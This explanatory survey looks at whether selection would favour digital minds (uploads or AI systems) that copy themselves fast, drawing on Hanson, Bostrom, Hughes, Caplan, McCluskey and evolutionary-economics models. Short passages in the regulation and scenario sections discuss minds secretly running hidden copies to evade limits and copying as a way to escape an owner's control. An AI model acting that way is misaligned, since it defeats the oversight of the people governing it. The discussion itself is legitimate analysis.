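# Selection for Fast Copying among Digital Minds, and Whether Such Preferences Last

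## How selection could act on the preferences of digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be an upload (also called an "emulation" or "em"), made by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it on a computer, or it might be an AI system that wasn't copied from a brain. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, and a copied mind would presumably start with the same preferences as its original. Since the 1990s, a handful of economists and philosophers have asked what would happen if some digital minds made more copies of themselves than others. Natural selection might fill the population with descendants of the minds that most wanted to copy themselves, and those descendants might or might not keep that preference.

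Calling a system a digital mind does not settle whether it is conscious. Some authors define the term more narrowly. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050, though the sample probably over-represents people who already think digital minds likely or important. Selection requires only that digital minds have preferences, and it is easier to accept that they have preferences than that they are conscious. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, treat a preference as part of a convenient explanation of how an intelligent, goal-directed process behaves, so on their account a digital mind can have preferences whether or not it feels anything.

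### Copying compared with having children

A human couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) compared this with a population of uploads, which could double in "days or less" because copying takes almost no time and each copy is mature from the start. Hanson (1994) had already noted in *If Uploads Come First* that copies also need no training. A copy of a lawyer has the lawyer's skills and can start earning the day it is switched on.

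Hanson called the remaining limits on how fast minds can copy themselves "economic and political", meaning who would pay for copies and who would try to stop them. Much of the cost is hardware, which Shulman and Bostrom expect manufacturers to produce rapidly as long as its economic output covers the cost of making it. However much a mind wants copies, it gets none if it has neither money nor a lender, or if its owner or government forbids copying and can enforce the ban.

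Inheritance also differs. A child receives a mixture of two parents' genes and picks up much of its outlook from other people. A copy starts with its original's entire mental state, and the two diverge only as their experiences do. Bostrom adds that software could verify each copy against the original before running it, which would make random copying errors negligible. Copying fidelity is how exactly a copy matches its original when it is made. Even a perfect copy can later undergo large value drift, which is change in its preferences through experience, learning or redesign.

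Hanson thought selection on human values was too slow to matter much at present, because the world changes faster than generations turn over. Fast copying would remove this limit by making generations much shorter.

### What natural selection requires

Natural selection does not require genes or even living things. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and there is a correlation between parents and offspring. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including a cultural one. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster.

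Variation in a preference means that minds differ in how strongly they hold it. If every digital mind came from a single upload with a single attitude to copying, selection could not act on that attitude until some of them changed. Inheritance means that copies of a mind with the preference tend to have it too. Differing reproduction means that the preference affects how many copies are made, and how soon. If no one will pay for the copies a mind wants, or the mind never acts on its wish for them, the preference makes no difference to reproduction, and selection cannot favour it however faithfully copies inherit it.

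In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) clarified Lewontin's wording. In his account, offspring must inherit the trait, but fitness itself need not be heritable. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random. He also sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. An investor who lends only to certain uploads, or a company that runs a million copies of one AI model and retires another, is therefore part of the selecting environment.

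He also shows that selection depends on how many offspring an organism leaves per unit of time, not just on how many it leaves in total. If two types of organism both reproduce by splitting in two, every individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet the type that splits faster takes over.

A lineage is an original mind together with all the copies descended from it. Its fitness is its long-run growth rate, normally in numbers, though some arguments about digital minds measure it in wealth. Calling a lineage fit does not praise it. In Bostrom's example, a plague that kills every mammal shows that the pathogen was fitter, but no one has to think the outcome is good.

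### Wanting copies, and copying for some other reason

A copying preference is a desire for more copies of oneself for their own sake, whereas instrumental copying serves some other goal. The Cold Takes blog essay *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* gives an example of instrumental copying, in which digital people copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem.

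Hanson imagines an upload, a contract lawyer, who is neutral about whether more minds like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she may well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and the copy can earn a lawyer's wage. Nothing stops her from agreeing again, so she keeps going until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept on a copy's behalf. By then her lineage may be very large, though she never wanted copies for their own sake. An upload who did want them would have a reason to keep making copies at even lower incomes.

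A lineage's fast growth is poor evidence that its members want to copy themselves, because selection acts on growth, and motives matter only through the behavior they produce. Bostrom points out that anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, and that hardly anyone does, because most people have no great desire for reproductive success in the abstract. They want to have sex and raise children, and those desires produced enough descendants in the environments where they evolved. Selection among digital minds could likewise favor some substitute for a desire to copy, such as ambition or a willingness to work for very little.

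### Favoured, kept, resisted

Selection favours a preference if lineages that start with it grow faster than lineages that start without it. Whether descendants keep the preference depends on what happens within each lineage after copying. For example, a mind enthusiastic about copying might found a lineage that outgrows all the others, but whose members lose their enthusiasm after some years of experience or a round of retraining. Most of the population would then descend from that mind without sharing its preference. A small lineage could also keep a preference that never helps it grow.

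If nearly all digital minds lack a preference for fast copying, can they keep it rare? Bostrom considered this question for a broader class of agents, those who would give up leisure and much else to maximise their fitness. He granted that advanced societies could screen out copying errors. But screening out errors would not remove individuals who had such preferences from the start. He thought it safe to assume that some people alive now would upload if they could and make many copies of themselves. In his view, their lineages would multiply and eventually dominate unless someone changed the conditions that make them fitter.

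### The replicator equation

The standard mathematical description of this process is the replicator equation. A replicator, as *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) defines it, is an object capable of self-reproduction with hereditary stability, and a digital mind with a copy function would qualify. The simplest version, with a constant fitness for each type, appears in the physicist Krug's *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018):

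dxₖ/dt = (fₖ − F) xₖ

Here xₖ is type k's share of the population, fₖ is its fitness, and F is the average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share. The proportional growth rate of a type's share equals its fitness minus the average. A type with above-average fitness therefore becomes more common, which raises the average and shrinks the type's advantage.

With only two types, and x as the share of the faster one, the equation becomes

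dx/dt = s x (1 − x)

where s is the difference between the two fitnesses. The ratio of fast to slow, x/(1 − x), then grows exponentially at rate s. Krug draws the consequence that the fitter type comes to dominate in the long run provided it was present at all at the start. Selection stops only when no differences in fitness remain.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population, one digital mind in a million has a strong preference for copying, and its lineage doubles every 10 days. All other lineages double every 20 days. These doubling times are invented, and both are longer than the one Bostrom thought possible.

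Every 20 days the fast type doubles twice and the slow type once, so the ratio of fast to slow doubles. The ratio must double about 20 times to rise a millionfold, from one in a million to one to one, which takes about 400 days. The equation gives 399 days, using fitnesses of 0.0693 and 0.0347 per day (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by each doubling time).

| Day | Doublings, fast type | Doublings, slow type | Share of fast type |
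|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.003% |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 30 | 15 | 3% |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 51% |
| 500 | 50 | 25 | 97% |

The fast type would remain a tiny minority for three quarters of the time it took to reach half, then grow to half within a few months. Its starting share matters far less than the gap between the growth rates. Starting at one in a billion would add only 200 days, but if the majority doubled every 11 days instead of every 20, the fast type would need about six years to reach half. With human-scale doubling times of 25 and 50 years, the same shift would take about a thousand years.

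The number of slow minds never falls in this example. If the population starts at a million, there are about a trillion slow minds by day 400. Bostrom says one type can outcompete another either by driving it extinct or by reducing it to an ever smaller fraction of the population and its wealth. The example shows only the second, milder kind.

### What the example assumes

If resources are free, a population of one million grows to more than two trillion in 400 days. Such growth cannot go on indefinitely, because somebody has to build and power the machines. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while unchecked copying is exponential. However, a ceiling on numbers would not by itself save the majority. Krug derives the two-type equation from a population of fixed size,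 in which each new individual displaces one chosen at random, and the shares still shift towards the fitter type. A shortage that hurts fast copiers more than others could change the outcome. Hanson expected this for minds that copy merely because they like having copies. They would gain numbers at first but later lose out in both wealth and population.

Luck also matters when the population size is fixed. In the worked example nobody deletes any minds, so the first fast copier cannot disappear. If each new copy instead replaces a random individual, a single newcomer with twice the usual fitness has only a 50% chance of founding a lasting lineage, according to Krug's formula for large populations.

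Real growth rates depend on surroundings, although the example holds both constant. Lewontin describes experiments on self-copying RNA molecules in which a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a chemical inhibitor and the original type every 4.1, close to the ratio in the example. At those speeds, a mutant that began as one in a million would make up half the population in under 80 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. For digital minds, the equivalent of the inhibitor might be a wage level, a tax or a licensing rule.

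Rates can also depend on who else is in the population, and this gives the majority its best chance of resisting. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys a more general replicator equation in which a type's fitness varies with the mix of types around it. Under some payoffs the resident type is evolutionarily stable, which means that newcomers die out if their initial share is below a threshold called the "invasion barrier", though they may succeed above it. Suppose most digital minds refused to lend to, hire or trade with anyone who copied without limit. A lone fast copier would have no one to deal with, but a large enough group of them could trade among themselves, which would make the boycott less effective. With constant rates there is no such barrier, and any fitter minority takes over if it survives its first few copyings.

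In this model, every copy inherits its original's growth rate exactly and keeps it permanently. If 1% of the fast copiers instead lost their preference for fast copying each day and fell back to the slower rate, and no slower copiers acquired it, the fast type would level off at about 71% of the population instead of approaching 100%. If the daily loss exceeded the fast type's advantage in daily growth, about 3.5%, the preference would never spread, even if each copy was perfect when it was made.

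## Scenario arguments about uploaded minds

In "If Uploads Come First", Hanson assumed that people would learn to upload minds before anyone built human-level AI. Engineers would model the small working parts of a brain without understanding how the whole brain thinks, much as a programmer can move a program to a new computer without rewriting it. The uploads would therefore have ordinary human skills and motives and would keep working for a living. AI has since advanced much further than brain emulation, so the order he assumed now looks unlikely. The selection argument could also apply to AI systems, but only if they differ in their preferences, can agree to or refuse copying, and can borrow money and earn wages.

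### Copying on borrowed money

When the contract lawyer in Hanson's example agrees to be copied, she keeps her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy starts with none of them. The copy may not need a gift of money, because anyone who expected to be repaid from its wages could lend it the price of its computer and body. If those wages are far enough above the least she would live on, the copy may be glad to exist even though it starts life in debt. Hanson thought the arrangement might look more like a joint investment than a simple loan, with the lender sharing the risk.

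Suppose, using invented figures, that a copy costs $20,000 to make, a contract lawyer earns $60,000 a year, and an uploaded lawyer would accept living on $15,000. If she borrows the money to make a copy, the copy could pay off the loan within a year. She can do this repeatedly, but each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, and she stops when it nears $15,000 plus the cost of the loan. If another upload would accept $10,000, that upload keeps copying after she stops, and the wage falls below what the first lawyer's copies will work for.

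Hanson granted that most uploads might reject this reasoning. Wages still fall if only a few accept it, as long as those few are too numerous to agree to keep wages high. The number of contract lawyers then rises, but many of the original ones lose their jobs, and copies of a single person do a large share of the work. The same thing can happen in a trade that no upload has learned yet, because investors can fund copies who intend to learn it if the wage covers the cost of training.

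He listed several things that would slow this down. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, and most people learn most jobs by watching co-workers, which takes time. A large family of near-identical minds might also lack the variety of ideas that creative work needs. That last problem could leave room for many lineages in some trades, while the others would only delay the process.

### Whose values survive low wages

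Copying could stop for two reasons. One is that almost no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage, which Hanson called a values limit. The other is that wages reach subsistence, where cutting a worker's living standard any further would reduce their output so much that they couldn't afford even the lower standard. With today's values, copying would reach the values limit first, because few people whose uploads would be productive would work for bare subsistence.

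Hanson did not expect the values limit to hold. Each fall in wages stops the copying of minds that won't accept the new wage, and the rest carry on. The population soon consists mostly of copies of the few initial uploads with the most extreme values, those willing to work for the lowest wages. (He meant wages per unit of output, so a very efficient worker could win without being the poorest.)

Selection at this stage acts on the preferences that the first uploads bring with them, without any mind having to change its own, so a lot depends on who those people are. Uploads would be copied more if they liked the company of their own kind, and less if they disliked competing with themselves for work. Once the extreme types dominate, preferences can change further only as fast as individual values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Hanson expected some variety even within a lineage.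 He said that identical twins differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart, and suggested that an upload with a million copies would try even harder to be different.

Investors could speed up selection by starting it before the first copy exists. When deciding which upload to lend to, they would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because such people would be the most likely to repay. Hanson also thought that someone would try to alter values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture if that worked, restarting from the same saved mind for each attempt. He did not recommend this, and he suspected that human values were varied enough to make it unnecessary.

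A favoured preference may not last if lenders choose minds for being "pliable", because minds whose values change easily may lose their present values the next time the market changes.

### Why reckless copiers lose

Over many generations, which for uploads means many rounds of copying, Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the greatest long-term financial return. Uploads can buy copies directly, so wealth turns into numbers more reliably than it does for humans. The return includes what the lineage earns from new copies, new skills and even leisure, if rested workers produce more. Uploads who are too shy about copying lose ground. So, eventually, do those who "go wild in copying" because they like the idea of having lots of copies. (For the general claim that inherited values come to favour maximum sustainable growth, he cited a model by the economists Hansson and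 Stuart.)

An invented example shows how reckless copiers can lead at first. Two lineages each start with 100 units of wealth. The spending lineage makes copies it can barely employ, running one for every unit of wealth, and its wealth grows by 2% a month. The investing lineage makes a copy only when nothing else would pay better, so it runs one for every four units, and its wealth grows by 10% a month. The spenders start with 100 copies and the investors with 25. After about 18 months the two lineages have equal numbers of copies, and after three years the investors have nearly four times as many copies and about 15 times as much wealth.

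Hanson didn't say how long the short term would last, and its length depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If the investors' wealth grew by 3% a month instead of 10%, they would need about 12 years to catch up in numbers. In that time, the spenders could, for example, use their numbers to change the law.

The argument also requires copiers to pay for their copies. If a government guaranteed every upload an income, the spending lineage need not run short of money until the government did. Bostrom thought the money for such a guarantee would run out very quickly if uploads could reproduce without limit. Stealing hardware would have a similar effect until the thieves were stopped.

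Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills", meaning consumption that does not pay for itself in long-term productivity, but not to become as poor as possible. This claim is more moderate than his talk of extreme values might suggest. The wish to raise children would be one of the hardest human values to change, but he expected it to decline, because a new child rarely offers enough to justify its cost when adults can be copied. Selection for copying could thus work against most people's desire to have children.

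### Death and risk

Hanson also expected selection on attitudes to death. Some copies would have a small chance of earning a great deal and a large chance of running out of money, after which creditors would evict them from their computers. Many people would refuse those odds because they regard eviction as death. Others might consider it no worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their experiences since the last copying. Hanson thought evolution would favor the second group.

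A lineage whose members accept a high risk of failure could gain a large advantage over one whose members refuse it. If 1,000 copies each take a 10% chance of earning 20 times what it cost to make them, about 900 will fail, but the 100 or so that succeed will bring in twice the cost of making all 1,000.

Hanson specified in a footnote that selection should favour roughly risk-neutral values over the long term, and he inferred that returns over short, independent periods should have roughly logarithmic value. On a logarithmic scale, going from one unit of wealth to two is worth as much as going from two to four, and losing everything is infinitely bad. This scale fits because wealth multiplies from one period to the next, so a lineage that repeatedly stakes its whole fortune will eventually lose it, however good the odds. Selection would therefore favour being ready to lose individual copies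 but cautious about the lineage's total wealth. The 1,000 ventures are a good bet only because they fail independently, and copies with the same blind spot could all fail together.

### Hughes and the case for regulation

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and the two argued about it by email in 2006. Hanson and Hughes (2007) published the exchange with closing remarks as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Much of it concerns whether Hanson was recommending the future he described; he said he was mainly forecasting it.

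Hughes's stronger objection was that a society can decide what selection favours. If competition eliminates everyone who dislikes working for low wages, governments can change the rules. He suggested a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that every upload must spend at least 30% of its processing time on unpaid personal enrichment. He also supported limiting how many copies uploads could make, arguing that people who don't exist yet have no right to be created.

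Hanson agreed that law could change the result but thought the drawbacks would be severe. Keeping wages far above the cost of making uploads would mean preventing most possible uploads from existing. To stop selection as well, governments would have to limit severely how many copies each individual made. He illustrated the incentive to evade wage regulation with an upload named John, who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Running an upload costs $1 a year, but regulation has raised the legal wage to $100 a year. Hiring legally would cost John $1 million a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers.

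John's copies presumably wouldn't report him, so inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or work out how many workers each product must have needed. They would have to do this in every country, since even one without the rule would attract the copying. Hughes agreed that this required global governance. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise wages to no more than about ten times their unregulated level. Hughes answered that governments don't give up on law because some people break it, and that surveillance would get cheaper, as it has with automatic speed detection on roads.

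Both men accepted that the scenario depends on uncontrolled copying, but they disagreed about the drawbacks of controlling it. Hughes is right that imperfect laws can still be worth having, but violations of a copying limit are more serious than speeding because copies can multiply. If most lineages obey the limit and a few evade it, the evaders grow fastest, so the limit favours minds that are willing and able to hide their copies.

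Commenting on the debate, the science fiction writer David Brin objected that Hanson's world resembled the early seas, where living things competed by producing as many offspring as they could. A more complex and dangerous environment might favour parents who invest heavily in a few offspring, as it did for humans. If a digital economy were like that, fast copying would not win. Giulio Prisco, the other commentator, expected minds to merge, split and exchange memories freely. That would also undermine the scenario, because it would be unclear which copies belonged to which lineage.

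### Additions in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded the 1994 article into a detailed picture of an economy run by ems. He now estimated that by the time 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available, almost all wages would have fallen to within roughly four times the cost of renting hardware and utilities. Copies of the 1,000 most productive humans would earn most of the wages. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson thought 1,000 people would supply all the variety in values and productivity that the economy needed.

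A skilled mind is as easy to copy as an unskilled one, so talent would bring a lineage more jobs and more copies but hardly any extra pay per copy. Hanson emphasised willingness to work for very little in the earlier article, but put more weight on skill in the book. His ems resemble Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and they love their jobs. In the book's introduction, he gives a long list of their typical traits, including patience, grit and devotion to work. The list does not include a desire for copies, though he described the em world as a whole as more fertile than ours. Most ems are copied as a means of getting a job done.

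In the book, Hanson uses "spur" for a copy that an em makes to do a task of a few hours, after which the copy ends or retires to a much slower speed. At any moment, most ems would be spurs. They would ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether they should die. The 1994 article treated indifference to death as something evolution would favour when a gamble came along, but in the book an em could not do an ordinary day's work without it.

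The em economy might double every month or so, and the early em era might last only a year or two before something stranger followed, although that would feel like millennia to fast-running ems. A year or two would allow about 12 to 24 doublings, which is ample time for large differences in copying to transform the population, but perhaps not for small differences in long-term return to do so.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), thought Hanson had not followed his own argument through. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans, Caplan argued, they would pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who will serve without complaint. He concluded that most of the detail in Hanson's book was close to the opposite of what would happen. Hanson expected ems to be married, religious and sociable because productive people today tend to be. But with billions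 of humans to choose from, an employer could look for people who are just as productive and have none of those other interests. Caplan's objection is strong about personal life, but it doesn't support the idea that selection would favor a love of copying, because his selfless employees wouldn't need that either.

### Bostrom on human preferences out of equilibrium

Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" that low birth rates in rich countries, where people have far fewer children than they could support, are poor evidence that minds with plenty of resources won't multiply without limit. He described human preferences as being in "evolutionary disequilibrium" because they have not caught up with contraception and sperm banks. If technology and society stayed the same, he thought, humans would probably evolve a direct desire for reproductive success or a strong instinctive dislike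 of birth control. A culture that valued large families might also spread before genes could change.

Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom thought uploading could reverse that almost at once, and that expansion into space would not help for long. If resources grow with the square of time, they quadruple during the second year, while a population that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold. Without social limits on reproduction, average income would fall until minds could no longer afford to copy themselves often.

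Up to this point Bostrom's reasoning is close to Hanson's, whose article he cites. He then described two ways such competition could go wrong for the minds themselves. In the first, which he called "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads buy specialised services to handle arithmetic, language and eventually their own decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, and competitors displace them. The economy might end up full of complex, productive systems, none of them conscious. In the second, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may still be conscious, but they spend their lives on repetitive labour because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone reproduce.

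Neither outcome requires minds to value copying for its own sake. In Bostrom's scenario, the winners are minds willing, for whatever reason, to give up anything that reduces their fitness. They resemble Hanson's long-term investors without the inessential pursuits, but Hanson allowed for leisure that helps minds compete, while Bostrom feared that no leisure would.

Bostrom considered whether play would survive as a form of display. Peacocks' extravagant tails signal health because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and humans may joke, dance and write poetry partly to show off similar qualities. He doubted that this would protect such activities among uploads. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly would also take fewer resources than having the mind prove its abilities with a poem. He added that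 some displays, such as the destruction of wealth in contests between chiefs, aren't worth preserving.

Bostrom used the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. Others could outcompete them by driving them extinct or by reducing them to a shrinking share of the population and wealth. To drive them extinct, the fitter agents would have to take their property, either by force or by influencing governments. Bostrom wasn't sure this would happen, even in a war. Unlike competing species of plants, intelligent agents can form alliances, and mind-scanning might let them prove that they would never switch sides. Some eudaemonic agents could negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe from then on.

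If governments enforced property rights, the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely but still lose the competition for unowned resources, including most of space. Bostrom considered that a disaster too, because of what the eudaemonic agents could otherwise have done with those resources. Hanson would probably judge the same outcome more favorably if the fast copiers' lives were worth living, since he said in his debate with Hughes that creating such lives should count as a moral good. Whether the eudaemonic agents' shrinking share is a tragedy therefore depends on what the majority's lives are like, and the two scenarios differ on this.

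Bostrom wrote that there was no strong reason for or against thinking that evolution would tend toward either dystopia by default. He said he aimed to weaken confidence that progress would continue on its own. If evolution did tend toward dystopia, he thought only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it.

### McCluskey on how much time there is

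Peter McCluskey replied to Bostrom in "ems evolve", a 2017 post on his blog Bayesian Investor. He compared losing something people value, such as consciousness or fun, in one identifiable step with losing it in millions of tiny ones, and found the gradual loss harder to prevent. Someone who gives up a millionth of what they value to double the rest has made a good trade, and each later trade looks just as good, but eventually it is hard to say what remains of the person.

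McCluskey was not very hopeful about global agreements. He thought they succeed when most people agree on what they want and how to measure it, and when detecting and punishing violations takes little effort compared with the gain from cheating. His main hopeful example was the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Policing software would be much harder. But he doubted enforcement had to be perfect. A world could tolerate violators on 1% or 2% of its territory and act only when they became common, much as societies live with some crime.

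Whether that would work depends on how fast the violators grow. McCluskey thought the gap between uploads and biological humans would be too large to wait for the 1% mark. Among ems, he expected any change to a mind to bring only a small gain in efficiency, which would leave the fastest ems plenty of time to react. If ordinary ems double every 30 days and violators already make up 1% of the population, the replicator equation from the previous section implies that violators would need about 54 years to reach half if they grow 1% faster, but less than seven months if they grow twice as fast.

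His reassurance is convincing for small improvements in efficiency, but it may not apply to a preference for copying. Two equally efficient minds could make enormously different numbers of copies if one stops at three and the other borrows all it can to make more. That difference could put minds eager to copy themselves in the fast case, at least until debt limited their copying.

McCluskey was less worried than Bostrom about endless work, because he thought people could design minds to enjoy working without losing much that he valued. He also imagined minds working hard until they had made the best possible use of the matter around them, then devoting their local resources to fun. He saw that this might fail, because storing the instructions for valuing fun takes some resources, and even a tiny disadvantage could matter over enough cycles of reproduction. He hoped cooperation would help,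 since rules that take little effort to obey are easier to agree on. He also warned that some part of his post would probably look foolish in hindsight.

### How much a scenario can settle

In his introduction, Hanson calls his conclusions about the em world educated and "often weak" guesses. He assumed one new technology, applied standard theories from existing sciences, and kept everything else simple. In the debate with Hughes, he defended this as normal practice in economics, where one starts with a model with little regulation because it is the easiest to analyse, then adds policies to see what changes. In passages that Econlib quotes from *The Age of Em*, he forecasts what would happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it", and assumes that enough ems would be willing to copy themselves and that ems had not organised to avoid competing with one another.

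Scenario arguments can establish conditional claims. If loans are available, labour markets are open and copiers can't collude, a few willing uploads are enough to bring wages down, and a reluctant majority can't prevent it just by declining to copy. This conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures. The argument also shows which assumptions an opponent would have to deny, such as the assumption that copying must stay unregulated, which Hughes denied.

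A scenario doesn't establish how likely its assumptions are, and it is weak evidence about which trait selection would favor. Starting from much the same technology, Hanson arrived at gritty and sociable high achievers, Caplan at selfless drudges, and Bostrom at minds that might not be conscious. They differ over what employers would look for and which human traits could be separated from productivity, and there is no economy of uploaded minds to check against. The growth rates are just as uncertain, and whether a majority would have time to respond depends on them.

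How much selection favors minds that want to be copied depends largely on who decides whether to copy them. In Hanson's 1994 scenario, the upload can refuse to be copied, so her attitude toward copying affects how many copies there are. In *The Age of Em*, he noted that many legal systems could govern copying. He thought em slavery was possible, though low wages would remove most of the profit from it. If an owner decides, selection favors the traits the owner wants, and the mind's own desire for copies matters only if it makes the mind more useful or helps it escape the owner's control.

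## Mathematical models of which preferences selection favours

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and work out what follows from them, but those in a small branch of the field treat preferences as products of natural selection. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes models in which a preference leads to certain behaviour, the behaviour leads to a pattern of births and deaths, and that pattern determines the growth rate of each type of individual. The fastest-growing type then takes over, as in the replicator equation.

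Most of these economists had humans in mind, often hunter-gatherers. Some of their simplifying assumptions are false of humans but would be true of exact copies, so a few of their results may fit digital minds better than they fit people.

### From preference to growth rate

Selection acts on motives only through behaviour, so two digital minds that save and copy in the same way will found equally fast-growing lineages, even if one wants copies for their own sake and the other needs them to staff a centuries-long research project. Selection could favour one over the other only where they would choose differently, for example if someone offered free copies that could do no research.

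The models therefore identify the behaviour that selection favours, along with every preference that would produce it. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2009) derive how people should trade off present against future reproduction, but they don't assume that people think about reproduction when deciding whether to save. In their 2008 working paper, they say it was easier for evolution to give people preferences over food, shelter and status than to make them calculate how their choices affect reproduction.

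Robson and Robalino explain that a plain wish for offspring would have worked badly because each person has so few that counting them is a poor guide to what works. In their example, one action produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and another has the opposite odds. Someone who tries each once and commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin after a tie, will choose the worse one a third of the time. An inborn liking for the better action avoids this mistake because it was shaped by the experience of many ancestors.

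A lineage of digital minds would have far more evidence. If it tried each course of action with 100 copies, it would pick the wrong one less than once in a million attempts. The human reason for wanting substitutes instead of descendants is therefore weaker for minds that make many copies of themselves. A direct preference for copying would handicap them less than it would have handicapped early humans, although this doesn't show that selection would favour it.

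### Fifty well-equipped copies against a hundred cheap ones

A hypothetical example simplifies the earlier contest between a spending lineage and an investing one. Both start with equal wealth. The spending lineage uses it to make 100 copies with basic hardware and little training, and grows by 1% a period. The investing lineage makes only 50 copies, equips them better, and grows by 3% a period.

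| Period | Lineage that starts with 100 | Lineage that starts with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 122 | 90 |
| 35 | 142 | 141 |
| 60 | 182 | 295 |
| 100 | 270 | 961 |

The smaller lineage is half the size of the larger one, and the ratio of its size to the other's grows by a factor of 1.03/1.01 each period. It catches up after ln 2 / ln(1.03/1.01) periods, or about 35. If it grew by 2% per period instead of 3%, it would take about 70.

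A mind that valued only copies could still choose either plan, depending on how much it discounts the future. Suppose it adds up all the copies that will ever exist in its lineage, counting later ones for less. If it discounts future copies by exactly 5% a period, it values the two plans equally. At a higher rate it prefers the 100 copies and its lineage loses, while at a lower rate it prefers the 50 and its lineage wins. Hanson's prediction that uploads who copy wildly will eventually lose out therefore applies to impatient uploads, since one that valued copies but took a long view could follow the winning plan. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar argument about long-run aims in general.

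### How much patience selection favours

The 5% markdown in the example is a discount rate, which is how much less someone values a benefit for each period they must wait. Several economists have tried to calculate which discount rate selection would favour.

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models an economy whose population depends on people's own choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest fitness that resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People then follow what economists call the golden rule, saving enough to give the highest consumption per person that can last. They act as if they were maximising the sum of average well-being over all present and future generations, without discounting the later ones. No one in the model has to care about justice between generations for this to happen,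 because selection has displaced the lineages that neglected their descendants.

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, objected that Hansson and Stuart had treated parents and offspring as genetically identical. A human mother shares half her genes with her daughter, so if she gives up a resource now so that her daughter will have more when she reaches the same age, selection favours the gift only if the daughter gains at least twice what the mother loses. In a growing population the gain must be even larger, because an extra descendant will be a smaller share of the population by then.

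Rogers assumed that human preferences had reached evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no mutation in patience could spread any further. He also assumed that people trade with one another until the market interest rate matches their own willingness to wait. These assumptions give

i = (ln 2)/T + p

where i is the real interest rate, T is the length of a generation and p is the long-run rate of population growth. With generations of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, and prehistoric growth close to zero, the formula gives about 2.4% a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with observed long-term rates, and usually rounded it to 2%.

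The formula contains a 2 because parent and child are related by one half. Rogers noted that the first term disappears if offspring are identical to their parents, since the gain is then multiplied by 1 instead of 2, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Hansson and Stuart's assumption is unrealistic for humans but nearly exact for digital minds that copy themselves. In an economy of exact copies, i would equal p.

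The missing term would partly return if copies changed after they were made. In Rogers's model, relatedness is the probability that the recipient of a benefit carries the same gene as the giver. If value drift caused one copy in ten to lose the relevant preference before it could use what its original had saved for it, relatedness would fall to 0.9. The discount rate would then rise by about 10.5% per generation of copying, making it less worthwhile to save for one's copies.

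The figure of 2% has not held up. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, a comment on Rogers's article, accepted his basic idea about where preferences come from but found two faults in the rest. The mathematical form he chose doesn't produce behaviour that is in evolutionary equilibrium. His result also requires parents to pass on some but not all of their resources, so that giving slightly more would bring neither gain nor loss. If the best choice is to give nothing or everything, that balance need not exist, and the interest rate doesn't follow. The same objection applies to i = p for digital minds. A lineage that puts all its income into new copies is at one of these extremes, so we can't infer from its choices a rate at which it is indifferent between present and future.

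### Growth plus mortality

Robson and Samuelson avoided interest rates and asked directly how reproduction now should trade off against reproduction later. If each individual's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, they found that

discount rate = population growth rate + death rate

An individual that delays reproducing falls behind because the rest of the population grows while it waits, and because it may die before it has any offspring.

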